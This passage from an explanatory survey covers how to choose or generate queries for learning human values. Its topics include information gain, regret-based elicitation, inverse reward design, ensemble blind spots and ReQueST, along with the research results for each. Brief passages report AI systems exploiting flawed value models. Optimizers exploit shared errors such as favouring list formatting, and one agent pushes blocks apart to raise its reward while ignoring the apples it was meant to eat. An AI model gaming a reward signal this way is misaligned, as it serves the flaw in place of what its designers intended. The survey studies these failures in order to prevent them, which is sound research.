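2. **Pick a pair.** It selects the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain.
3. **Choose the query.** It asks the question expected to reveal most about that difference.

Lindner and colleagues argue against a seemingly more direct method, asking whatever reveals most about which policy is best. They argue that it wastes queries when several policies are almost equally good, because it hardly matters which one the system then picks. Running an optimizer for every plausible value function also takes a lot of compute. Best-of-N selection takes a modest amount, because each value model only has to score the same N futures.

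An older approach needs less computation. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) starts with upper and lower bounds on the reward of each action in each situation. One strategy is to ask about the reward with the widest gap between its bounds. Another is to first multiply each gap by how often that situation and action come up, either in the current plan or in the rival plan that would make the current one look worst. If neither plan involves the uncertain reward, a question about it cannot reduce the maximum regret.

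Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer specify what has to be right. The designer supplies a function $f$ that measures how well two value functions agree, for example on how they rank a chosen set of futures. The method then picks

$$\arg\max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[f(R_w,R_{w'})\big]$$

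Here $w$ and $w'$ are two value functions drawn from the belief after answer $a$. The query is meant to make the remaining candidates agree on the futures where agreement matters, which may be hard for a rater to judge. In one of the paper's examples, people compare the writing in ordinary paragraphs, while the value model will later score scientific articles. In the paper's experiments, the method did up to 85% better than standard information gain at learning rewards that carry over to new settings.

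Plain information gain is useful because the designer may not know what the decision will be. Houlsby and colleagues note that, in machine learning generally, the eventual task may be unknown or a model may have to serve several tasks. Suppose the town rules out both the clinic and the dolls, leaving the statue and the paint. The statue question is now worth 0.5 points and the dolls question 0.25, so the ranking reverses. The same problem arises when a value model will later guide a stronger optimizer, because EVOI counts only the options in today's pool and the optimizer may find others. A designer could reasonably split the budget between questions chosen by information gain and questions chosen by EVOI.

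### Questions people can answer

A question that is informative in theory can be very hard for a person to answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast it should move, with any speed from 0 to 10 meters per second equally likely. With volume removal, the robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second, because a perfectly reliable answer would rule out half the possible speeds, but the person can't see the difference.

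Information gain discourages this because the second term in its formula subtracts the rater's own uncertainty. Suppose two value functions are equally likely. For one query, they predict a 95% and a 5% chance that the rater will choose A. For another, they predict 60% and 40%. The average prediction is 50% for both queries, so uncertainty sampling and volume removal score them the same. Information gain is about 25 times higher for the clear-cut query (0.71 bits) than for the close one (0.03 bits).

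In a small user study, fifteen people did simulated tasks and twelve worked with a real robot arm. Each answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by volume removal and half by information gain, without knowing which was which. They found the information-gain questions easier in every task. Volume removal produced several pairs that people couldn't tell apart. In the two simulated tasks, people also preferred the behavior the robot learned from information gain.

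This result depends on a model of the rater, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. In that model, a question is hard when the two options have nearly equal value. But two futures can be far apart in value and still be hard to compare because the descriptions are long, or because a rater misses the one sentence that says the smiling figures are dolls. The formula would then overestimate how reliable the answer is and overrate the query.

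Trade-offs are also a problem. A comparison between a future with much freedom and little wildlife and one with the reverse has a large $\Delta\phi$ and perhaps an even chance of either answer. D-optimal design favors such comparisons, but raters may find them agonizing to answer. Bıyık and colleagues tried a penalty that steers selection toward pairs in which one feature differs much more than the rest. Adding an "about equal" button reduced the number of wrong answers in their simulations.

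Difficult questions also take longer. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, therefore rank queries by expected bits of information per unit of cost. They timed people recruited online who judged whether words were positive or negative, then ran simulated raters to see how many queries a classifier needed:

| Query | Most it can reveal | Expected time | Queries to reach 75% accuracy | Total time |
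|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 bit | 4.4 seconds | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 3 bits | 6.5 seconds | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark the cutoff | 6.9 bits | 17.3 seconds | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking gives the most information per question, but picking one of four is slightly faster overall. This could easily change with written futures, because reading four of them takes much longer than reading four words. *QUIVER* (2026) uses a similar ratio to decide between asking a person about their preferences and running another evaluation of a candidate solution.

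The choice of rater also affects how informative an answer is. Liu and colleagues describe models in which rater $j$ has a reliability $\beta_j$ that multiplies the gap in scores. With a gap of one point, a rater with $\beta=1$ picks the better future 73% of the time, and one with $\beta=3$ does so 95% of the time. If two equally likely value functions each score a different future one point higher, the first rater's answer provides 0.16 bits of information about which function is right, and the second's provides 0.72. A designer could pay the second rater four times as much and still get slightly more information per dollar. But most of these models assume that a rater is equally reliable on every topic. Reliability here is also measured against one shared value function, so a rater with different values would look careless.

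### Filling a batch

Most acquisition functions are greedy, meaning they select the best next query without accounting for the ones after it. Finding the best sequence of queries is computationally infeasible in general, but Houlsby and colleagues cite results showing that greedy selection can come close to the best sequence. Waiting for each answer and refitting the value model before choosing the next query is slow, so teams usually send raters many queries at once.

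Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2022), in *APReL*, a software library for these methods, warn that sending the top-scoring queries fills the batch with nearly identical ones. If a description of the statue scores 1 bit, so does the same description with one word changed, but the two answers together still provide only 1 bit. The statue and the dolls together provide 1.5 bits, although the dolls score lower on their own. With those two answers, the designer can identify function 3 or function 4 exactly, or narrow the choice to functions 1 and 2.

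The library includes four ways to enforce diversity. All of them first discard queries with low scores, then look for variety among the rest:

- **Medoids** sorts the queries into clusters and takes the most central query from each.
- **Boundary medoids** does the same, but only with queries at the outer edge of the set.
- **Successive elimination** finds the two most similar queries, drops the less useful one, and repeats until the batch is the right size.
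- **Determinantal point processes (DPPs)** score whole batches for usefulness and variety together.

*APReL* describes successive elimination as often the most efficient of the three simpler methods. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) puts DPPs first. A DPP gives each batch a probability proportional to a determinant. For two queries with usefulness $u_1$ and $u_2$ and similarity $s$ between 0 and 1, it is

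$$u_1^2\,u_2^2\,(1-s^2)$$

Two queries that each have a usefulness of 1 and a similarity of 0.95 score about 0.10 as a pair. Replacing one of them with an unrelated query half as useful raises the score to 0.25, so the DPP favors the more varied pair.

All four methods rely on a similarity measure, so they may drop one of the two sentences about the patient's consent as a near-duplicate, even when the value models' predictions for that sentence differ sharply. Joint information gain avoids this by comparing the predicted answers instead of the wording, but it takes more computation for large batches.

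### Futures the designer never considered

Sometimes the first evidence about values is a scoring rule that a designer wrote by hand. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat such a rule as evidence about what the designer wants and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a scoring rule and tests it on maps with dirt and grass, where it works well. The robot then meets lava, which the rule doesn't penalize. If the robot followed the rule literally, it might drive into the lava.

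The method assumes that a designer is likely to write a rule $\tilde w$ if it leads to good behavior in the training environment $\tilde M$:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*,\tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{true value of the behavior } \tilde w \text{ produces in } \tilde M]\big)$$

Here $w^*$ is the true value function, and $\beta$ reflects how good the designer is at writing rules. The training maps have no lava, so the engineer's rule would have worked equally well there whether she hated lava or loved it. The rule is therefore no evidence of how she feels about lava, and the robot should stay as unsure about that as it was before it saw the rule.

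Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined this uncertainty with cautious planning, in which the robot scores each route by its worst result under any plausible value function, then picks the route with the highest score. In simple grid worlds, the robot reliably avoided lava. It also handled a version of the doll problem. Two sensors agreed on every training map, but on the test maps lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The robot went to a target that both sensors identified as a target.

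Caution rules out good surprises along with bad ones. The robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up queries to the designer to be key to fixing this problem.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives a method for choosing those queries. In its example, Alice is setting up a flight-booking assistant. She adjusts its scoring rule until it picks the best flight on offer, a $7 nonstop. The assistant never wrongly picks an overnight flight during this setup, so she forgets to penalize them, and later it books one for her.

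In their method, Alice chooses between *scoring rules* after seeing what each would do. One rule leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the best flight available, so Alice would never have looked at this choice while tuning her rule. When she picks the $8 flight, the system learns that she dislikes flying overnight.

Small queries help because they make raters compare options other than their favorite. If Alice can choose from ten rules at once, she will always name her favorite, so her answer is one of ten and gives at most 3.3 bits of information. Comparing the rules two at a time can eventually reveal her full ranking, which is one of about 3.6 million, or 21.8 bits.

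The method chooses each set of rules by expected information gain. In tests with 20 features, it usually asked 20 queries, and its greedy search did as well as picking the best of 10,000 random queries. It could learn value functions with hundreds of interactions between features from questions about simple additive rules, as long as its candidate functions included interactions. This matters for cases like happy faces and real experience, where the value of one feature can depend on the other. But all the answers came from simulated people who behaved exactly as the model assumed.

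Active inverse reward design can cover futures that the designer overlooked, but only if they are possible in the training environment. The overnight flights, for example, were already on the list. If the training maps contain no lava, no scoring rule can lead the robot into it, so comparing rules won't reveal how bad lava is. Mindermann and colleagues hoped to reduce this problem by actively choosing the training environments too. For written futures, that would mean writing new ones that include what the existing ones lack, such as lava.

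## How much uncertainty-driven selection saves over random choice

Choosing queries by uncertainty takes extra computation and a trustworthy measure of uncertainty, so it is only worth doing if it beats picking queries at random, which requires neither. In experiments so far, the savings range from none to about tenfold. The largest savings come from experiments with simulated raters, which are programs that answer queries in place of people. Results with human judgments are mixed.

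### Tests on human judgments

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), an early test on language models, found no selection method that did significantly better than random choice. The test used 92,858 recorded human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and each method received the answers to 4,096 of them. At each step, the method picked one comparison from 16 drawn at random. The methods were uncertainty sampling, ensemble disagreement, and Thompson sampling, which draws one value model from the ensemble at random and chooses based on its predictions. A similar disagreement method had helped on most of the tasks in the 2017 experiments.

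Gleave and Irving tested how well an ensemble's disagreement about a comparison predicted its error. They trained one model on all the human answers, used it in place of the rater, and trained an ensemble on a sample of its answers. The correlation between disagreement and error, which would be 1 if disagreement ranked the errors perfectly, was about 0.25 with three value models and never exceeded 0.36, even with 42.

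They suspected that the value models were too alike because all of them started from the same pretrained language model. Fine-tuning needs few judgments because it stays close to what the model learned in pretraining, but for the same reason the models in the ensemble make similar predictions. They also noted that random choice may be hard to beat on a task as narrow as judging summaries.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, had more success with human answers. They start from a weakness of D-optimal design, which considers how uncertain a score gap is but not whether the winner is already clear. Suppose one pair of futures has an estimated gap of 5 points, give or take 3, and another pair has a gap of 0.5 points, give or take 1. The first estimate is less precise, but its winner is settled because the gap is at least 2 points. The second could still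 go either way. Their greedy method subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the margin of error, which gives −2 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, and asks about the pair with the highest result.

They tested the method on recorded human comparisons of chatbot answers, published by the AI company Anthropic. Averaged over 50 runs, it predicted unseen human choices better than random selection and four other methods. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. They also used the value model from each method to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger value models rated the tested method's picks above those of every alternative, though some differences were within the margin of error.

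Zhao and Jun kept the language model frozen and trained only a linear layer on top of it. This may help explain why they succeeded where Gleave and Irving failed, since standard formulas give a linear layer's uncertainty without an ensemble.

They also proved a guarantee for a more elaborate method. With any chosen probability below 100%, it learns to predict the more likely winner of every comparison in the pool. The number of queries depends mainly on

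$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\,\max_{z}\,\frac{z^{\top}H(\lambda)^{-1}z}{(z^{\top}\theta^*)^2}$$

Here $z$ is the difference in features between two futures, $\theta^*$ is the list of true weights, $\lambda$ is the share of queries that goes to each comparison, and $H(\lambda)$ is the Fisher information from those queries. The numerator measures how uncertain the estimated gap is, and the denominator is the square of the true gap, so halving every gap roughly quadruples this term. If the true gaps are not too large, the term is within a constant factor of the minimum that any method needs.

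For example, suppose there are 100 comparisons, each about a different feature. The true gap is one point in 99 of them and 0.1 in the other. A method that considers only the margin of error keeps asking about all 100 until it has settled the closest one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that takes 100/0.1² = 10,000 queries, while the greedy method needs 100 + 1/0.1² = 200.

But about half of those 200 queries go to a comparison on which raters would split 52.5% to 47.5%. Getting it wrong would make an optimizer's choice worse by a tenth of a point. The guarantee gives that mistake the same weight as one about a catastrophe, unlike the methods that select queries by whether the answers would change a decision. It also assumes that the value function is a weighted sum of the features and that raters' preferences stay fixed, and it covers only comparisons in the pool.

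Zhou and Biyik (2026) tested simulated raters and people on the same kind of task in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. They compared five ways of tracking a neural network's uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, such as running and navigating mazes. Each value model started with eight answers, then received answers to 60 queries chosen from 150,000 pairs of clips, either by information gain or at random. The table gives the results with simulated raters, who answered roughly 5% to 15% of the queries wrongly. The gain is in a normalized score for how quickly the value model learned to predict answers.

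| Way of tracking uncertainty | Gain from choosing queries | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | under 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a bell curve around the trained weights) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling many versions of the last layer | 0.03 | under 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF (Zhou and Biyik's method) | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

PreferenceEKF tracks uncertainty about 200 combinations of the network's parameters and updates them after each answer. It was among the best learners overall, although choosing queries raised its score by only 0.01. When both used chosen queries, it scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble, so PreferenceEKF with random queries was still about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with chosen ones. A designer with a poor learning method may therefore gain more by replacing it than by choosing queries carefully.

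Zhou and Biyik then used real answers from crowd workers. None of the five methods did better with chosen queries than with random ones, and none predicted the answers well. They think this is because the answers came from many people with different preferences, while the methods assume a single rater. That is plausible, but they did not test it by learning from one person at a time.

*Asking Smarter Questions* studied people one at a time, on a coffee-carrying task. Standard active learning starts with everything the demonstrations seem to imply, including false conclusions about features the person neglected. The new method keeps only what the robot learned about well-demonstrated features. It also assumes that features a language model labels irrelevant have weights near zero.

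In simulation, starting with a better initial belief improved the robot's performance over standard active learning by an average of 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four queries in one of the 20 setups. These figures don't measure the total saving over random choice.

In the user study, twelve people answered ten queries for each task. The corrected starting belief significantly improved what the robot learned, and so did telling people which feature the robot was unsure about. The explanation also lowered their reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But the study didn't test random query selection. Participants also judged clips by four goals the researchers gave them, such as keeping the cup upright, so the results don't show how well the method would learn people's own values.

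### Tests with simulated raters

The tenfold savings come from a Google DeepMind paper, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024). A small language model, Gemini Nano, wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and a selection method picked two for the rater to compare. The rater was a value model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on human preferences.

The best method was double Thompson sampling, which works in three steps:

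1. **Pick a favorite.** It draws one of ten value models at random and takes the response that model scores highest.
2. **Pick a rival.** It draws value models again until one has a different favorite.
3. **Ask.** The rater compares the two favorites.

In the town example, three of the four value functions score the smiling dolls highest and one scores the clinic highest. Double Thompson sampling would therefore always have raters compare the dolls with the clinic and never show them the statue.

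One uncertainty-driven method needed about a tenth as many queries to match the performance that random pairs reached after 30,000. Another method chose the pair with the most disagreement about how the rater would answer. It did very well at first but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept refining the scores of responses that were already clearly poor.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) moved to a nine-billion-parameter language model and an ensemble of 100 small networks. The language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the rater compared the pair whose predicted outcome varied most across the networks. One prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The least useful pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most useful was "positive" and "Neutral."

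This system used fewer than 20,000 answers to match a conventional one trained on 200,000. If each answer took ten minutes, that would save about 15 working years.

This system used the disagreement rule that had underperformed in 2024. The rule may have worked better this time because the language model was updated after every 64 answers, so fewer of the responses to choose from were poor. The conventional system took all its responses from the original language model. The tenfold saving therefore combines the benefits of continual updating and of choosing queries by uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues report that each contributes a large gain.

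They also project a thousandfold saving at one million answers, but this is an extrapolation. Their training set had 200,000 prompts, and the projection extends the conventional system's curve to a billion answers.

The savings are larger with simulated raters than with people, and random noise alone doesn't explain the difference. In the 2024 study, the simulated rater gave the same answer twice only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. But its noise followed the Bradley–Terry formula, which the value models also assumed. Its preferences also never changed, and it was related to the language model learning from it, which may have made its judgments easier to learn than a person's.

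### Raters who do not fit the model

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) identify three assumptions behind these methods: that a person's preferences are stable and don't depend on the order of the questions, that the candidate value functions include something close to those preferences, and that answers are not too noisy. They argue that research in moral psychology gives reasons to doubt all three when the questions are moral.

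When simulated raters violated the assumptions, active learning did no better than random choice in some settings, and worse in others. It still worked when the raters' preferences were only slightly unstable or noisy and the candidate functions were approximately right.

Bad answers can do more harm in active learning than in random selection because each answer affects which questions come next. Suppose a rater in the town example misses the sentence saying that nobody lives in the doll district, and approves of the district. If the system treats every answer as correct, it rules out function 4. The three remaining functions all predict approval, so the dolls have an information gain of zero and the system never selects them again, whereas random selection eventually would.

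Allowing for mistakes helps. If the system assumes that 10% of answers are wrong, the same answer lowers function 4's probability from 25% to 3.6%, and later answers can raise it again. Raters who change their minds are harder to deal with, because their earlier answers may have been correct when they gave them.

Raters may also make more mistakes on selected queries than on random ones, because informative queries can be hard to answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the example of a choice between a very bad trajectory and an irrelevant one.

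Even when raters behave as the model assumes, a poor selection rule can do worse than random choice. In a simulation by Zhao and Jun, 60 comparisons had clear winners and 40 were close. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on the close ones, which all tested nearly the same thing, so it learned little about many of the clear ones. It performed significantly worse than every other method, including random selection.

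### Blind spots that an ensemble shares

A blind spot is a region of futures where the value model is wrong but shows no sign of uncertainty. An ensemble has a blind spot wherever all its value models make the same mistake.

Suppose five value models all overrate the same 5% of futures, and each overrates a further 1% that the others score correctly. Selecting by disagreement would then pick the 5% of futures where one model differs from the rest. If raters judged all of those and training corrected every mistake, the models would agree everywhere but still overrate the shared 5%, so each model's error rate would fall by only a sixth, from 6% to 5%. With random selection, about one query in 20 would come from the futures that all five overrate.

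Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found such shared errors in practice. They compared ensembles whose members all started from one pretrained model with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. The second kind generalized better, which supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion. But optimizers could still exploit both kinds, because all the value models shared some errors, such as overrating answers formatted as lists. Separate pretraining cannot remove a bias that comes from the judgments, because every member learns from them.

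Treating agreement as evidence of correctness can make shared errors worse. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, using math problems with known answers. They rewarded a language model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Its performance improved at first and then collapsed as training reinforced the majority's mistakes.

Wang and colleagues gave the model the correct answers to a limited number of problems. This did not prevent the collapse when they chose the problems at random or by how the model's answers were distributed. They got much better results by choosing the problems where the correct answer would most change the training signal. Because that choice requires knowing the answers in advance, they trained a classifier on the problems already checked to predict which others would be most useful. With correct answers for 20% of the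 problems, this method consistently beat training on majority votes alone.

A designer could try the same with values by training a separate model to predict where raters will contradict the ensemble. But that model would learn from past contradictions, so it might fail to predict a kind of mistake that raters had never exposed.

Another option is to compare models from different companies. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated scenarios that force a choice between two values and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' behavior differed significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios. Strong disagreement often pointed to a problem in the developers' written rules for their models, such as a contradiction or ambiguity.

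Scenarios like these are good candidates for human judgment, but the study did not measure whether choosing them would take fewer queries than choosing at random. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they too may share blind spots.

### When the method pays

Choosing queries by uncertainty is most likely to be worthwhile when judgments are expensive, the rater's preferences are stable, and useful questions are rare in the pool. It also needs an uncertainty measure that is higher where the value model is wrong.

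Random queries work less well when informative pairs of clips are rare, as a test in *Asking Smarter Questions* illustrates. A real robot arm carried a knife through a kitchen with a cat in it. When the demonstrations had neglected where the knife pointed, random queries worked about as well as chosen ones, because many pairs of clips differed in that respect. When the demonstrations had neglected the distance to the cat, both random queries and standard active learning left the knife passing closer to it. Only the methods with a corrected starting belief kept the knife well away.

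Computing time also matters. In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, choosing and learning from 60 queries took about 12 minutes with PreferenceEKF and 13 hours with last-layer sampling, which learned about as well. People can compare 60 short clips in five minutes, so 13 hours of computing would make little sense for clips. A rater would need ten hours to judge 60 written futures at ten minutes each, so a long computation could be worthwhile if it avoided many such judgments.

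A designer can check the uncertainty measure before relying on it by having raters answer, say, 300 random queries that the value models have not trained on. If most of the wrong predictions are on queries where the models disagree, choosing by disagreement is promising. If the wrong predictions are spread evenly, the designer may as well keep choosing at random.

The same 300 answers have a 95% chance of including at least one future from a blind spot that covers 1% of the pool. But they will almost certainly miss a blind spot that covers a millionth of the pool, and selecting futures by disagreement is unlikely to find it either, so someone has to produce a future from it deliberately.

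## Generating informative futures to order

Choosing well from a pool does not help if the pool lacks the futures whose ratings would correct the value model. The alternative is to construct each future to answer a specific question about the rater's values. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest procedure for this, called reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization (ReQueST). It searches a learned simulator for the futures that would be most useful for a rater to judge.

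The trolley problem, in which a train can stay on its track or switch to another, illustrates the idea. Suppose raters have only seen cases where one track is empty, or where fewer people stand on the current track than on the other. Someone who wants as few deaths as possible and someone who refuses to redirect harm onto anybody would give the same answers. They would disagree if five people stood on the current track and one on the other. Ordinary footage rarely contains such a case, but ReQueST is designed to construct it.

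### How ReQueST builds a query

The procedure has five steps:

1. Record behavior in a training environment, without any ratings, and train a generator on the recordings. The generator is a model that predicts how situations unfold.
2. Search the generator for a trajectory that scores well on one of four aims.
3. Have the rater label every step of that trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. After one trajectory for each aim, refit an ensemble of four value models on all the labels so far. Repeat from step 2 until the rater is satisfied with the predictions.
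5. Deploy a planner, which uses the generator to predict where each course of action leads and picks the one with the highest predicted value.

The generator gives a probability to any trajectory $\tau$, made up of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$:

$$p(\tau) \propto p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

A trajectory has a high probability if it begins in a plausible situation and each step plausibly follows from the one before. The search in step 2 then looks for

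$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{\tau}\; J(\tau)+\lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here $J(\tau)$ measures how well the trajectory serves the current aim. The second term penalizes improbable trajectories, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

In the earlier town example, suppose the aim is to find the future with the highest predicted value. The smiling dolls average 6.5 points and the clinic 2, and the generator gives the dolls a probability of one in a million and the clinic one in ten. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the dolls score 5.1 and the clinic 1.8, so the rater sees the dolls. With $\lambda = 1$, the dolls score −7.3 and the clinic −0.3, so the rater sees the clinic. The choice switches at a $\lambda$ of about 0.39. Random sampling would rarely produce the dolls, but a search with a small $\lambda$ can find them directly.

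The search uses gradient ascent. Software calculates how a small change to each part of the trajectory would change the total, adjusts the trajectory to increase the total, and repeats. For images, it adjusts a compressed version, which reduces a frame of a racing game from 12,288 numbers to 32. This saves computing time and keeps the pictures more realistic, because most arbitrary settings of 12,288 numbers would look like static.

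The designer turns labels into scores by fixing a value for each label. In one test, a good step was worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. If the ensemble assigns a step a 90% probability of being good, 5% of being neutral and 5% of being unsafe, the step's predicted value is 0.4.

### Four aims and the errors they expose

Calculating the expected value of information is infeasible here, and the designer may not know where the system will end up operating. Reddy and colleagues therefore used four simpler aims. The examples in the table come from a racing game in which a car should stay on the road:

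| Aim | Error it can expose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum uncertainty | A boundary between good and bad in the wrong place | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Highest predicted value | A future that the value model overrates | The car drives down the road and takes a turn |
| Lowest predicted value | A danger missing from the labels, or a harmless future mistaken for one | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
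| Novelty | A mistake in a region nobody has asked about | The car stands still |

For uncertainty, ReQueST uses ensemble disagreement. If $p_i$ is model $i$'s prediction for a step and $\bar p$ is the average of the four, the measure is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} D_{KL}(p_i \parallel \bar p)$$

averaged over the steps of the trajectory. For a single step, this equals the expected information gain from earlier, if the four models are equally likely to be right. It therefore also misses mistakes that all four share.

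Searching for the futures with the highest predicted value can catch some of these errors. If all four models overrate the dolls equally, the high score still makes the dolls a likely query. This is a simple form of adversarial search, and it matches what an optimizer will do later, so the rater sees the futures the value model rates highest before anyone acts on them.

Reddy and colleagues include the lowest predicted value because it helped in practice, though they don't consider it a stand-in for the value of information. Unsafe steps are rare in ordinary recordings, and a network trained on very few of them recognizes them poorly.

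The novelty score averages a similarity penalty over all the states that raters have already labeled. The penalty is 1 for a labeled state at distance 0, 0.37 at distance 1, and only 0.007 at distance 5. The search therefore moves away from nearby labeled states but gains almost nothing by going farther once none are close, whereas farthest-point selection keeps rewarding greater distance.

Every aim except novelty can still miss a terrible future if all four models give it about the same middling score. An optimizer would not pick that future while better-scoring ones are available, but it might if circumstances changed and ruled those out.

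### Results with simulated raters

Reddy and colleagues tested their method on three tasks, with programs as raters. For comparison, they also trained value models on recordings from the training environment. One baseline used recordings of a system trying to maximize the current predicted value, much as Christiano and colleagues had done, and the other used recordings of random actions.

The simplest sequential task was navigation on a square map, with a goal toward the lower left and a trap toward the upper right. During training, the agent started in the lower left corner, so it reached the goal without coming near the trap. In the test, it started in the upper right corner and had to get around the trap.

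The early labels came from a few demonstrations, in which steps near the starting corner were neutral and steps farther up and to the right, inside the goal, were good. The value model extrapolated that going even farther would be good too, so ReQueST's highest-value queries were at first in the upper right corner of the map. The rater labeled them neutral, which corrected the mistake before any agent acted on it. Later, the highest-value queries clustered in the goal and the lowest-value ones in the trap. The uncertain queries were along the edges of both, and the novel ones were in the corners.

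ReQueST's value model recognized all of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines recognized none of them, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

This search was easy, though, because a query could show any point on the map and the researchers had written the generator by hand. A baseline that queried random points across the whole map also learned the task, but more slowly. Much of ReQueST's advantage here came from being able to query places the agent had never visited, and less came from the four aims.

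The second task was recognizing handwritten digits. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, and the test environment only 0 to 4. ReQueST did much better than the baselines because the researchers had trained its generator on all ten digits, so it could synthesize the missing ones. A generator trained only on 5 to 9 would probably have struggled to produce a convincing 2.

The third task was the racing game, with clips of 50 steps. ReQueST beat both baselines and clearly beat random clips from its own generator. This is the best evidence from the three tasks that the aims themselves are useful.

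On the digit and navigation tasks, ReQueST's advantage depended on the environment changing between training and test. When Reddy and colleagues tested the value models in the training environment instead, ReQueST did no better than ordinary footage, and sometimes worse. Labels for futures the system never encounters don't help much. But in the racing game, ReQueST did better even though the starting conditions were the same in training and test. The ordinary footage was repetitive and rarely showed the car leaving the road. Generated queries are therefore worth the effort when the existing footage lacks something needed to train the value model, whether or not the environment changes.

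Reddy and colleagues also removed one aim at a time. On the digits, removing the uncertainty aim hurt performance. Removing the novelty aim hurt at first but helped later, because the novel images tended to be grainy versions of the same few digits. In navigation, only removing the uncertainty aim made a difference. In the racing game, removing the aim of finding the lowest predicted value hurt most, since hardly anything else produced unsafe driving.

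A designer working with a new kind of future won't know in advance which aim will matter most, so it makes sense to start with all four. Each result comes from only three runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Realistic queries against informative ones

The best value of $\lambda$ also differed between tasks. When $\lambda = 0$, there is no penalty for improbable trajectories. When $\lambda = \infty$, in Reddy and colleagues' notation, the search chooses only the starting point and the actions, and the generator predicts everything that follows.

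An intermediate $\lambda$ worked best for the digits. In navigation, $\lambda = 0$ was essential, because the agent moved too slowly to reach the trap in the single step that a query showed. The researchers had designed that task as a check, expecting $\lambda = 0$ to succeed and $\lambda = \infty$ to fail. In the racing game, $\lambda = \infty$ did best.

Clips made with $\lambda = 0$ fit their aims more strongly but looked less realistic. For example, the novelty clip showed the car heading for the white void beyond the edge of the map instead of staying still. When the search could choose every state freely in this game, the clips were incomprehensible even with a large $\lambda$. The researchers solved this by starting each clip from a real frame and restricting how far each later frame could depart from the generator's predictions.

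These tests probably understate how much realism matters for human raters. The simulated rater for the digits labeled each image by comparing it with the most similar real digits, so it gave an answer no matter how grainy the image was. A person shown the same image might guess, give up or see something else. So the best $\lambda$ for human raters could be higher.

But a high $\lambda$ works against the purpose of generating futures. The dolls are improbable under any generator trained on ordinary life, and so is much of what a powerful optimizer might bring about. Ideally, a query would be easy to understand without having to be likely. ReQueST uses a single penalty for queries that are unlikely and queries that are hard to understand, so the penalty doesn't distinguish a clear description of a strange future from a garbled description of a normal one.

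### A 3D world with human contractors

DeepMind's companion article, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019), acknowledged that ReQueST had only worked in simulated settings with fairly simple dynamics. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) then tried it in a 3D world with people as raters. The agent had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate it could open by stepping on a button. It could fall off the edge of the arena in one version of the task, and had to avoid touching two red blocks in the other.

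Most of the human work went into the generator. Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe, for a total of 160 person-hours. They produced about 15,000 recordings, and training the generator on them took about two weeks.

The judgments took only ten person-hours. Contractors watched short generated clips and drew a curve for each, showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. They first drew 500 curves for clips of random actions. The researchers trained a value model on these, then searched for clips with the highest and lowest predicted value and collected 100 curves for each kind. They did not use the uncertainty or novelty aims.

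In the version with the edge, this approach led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than standard reinforcement learning. All of its falls were mistakes contractors made while exploring. Even in the best case, the standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay away from the edge. It eventually ate all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two. In the version with the blocks, only the ReQueST agents managed the task. The standard agent's reward was set by the distance between the blocks, so it learned to push them apart and ignored the apples.

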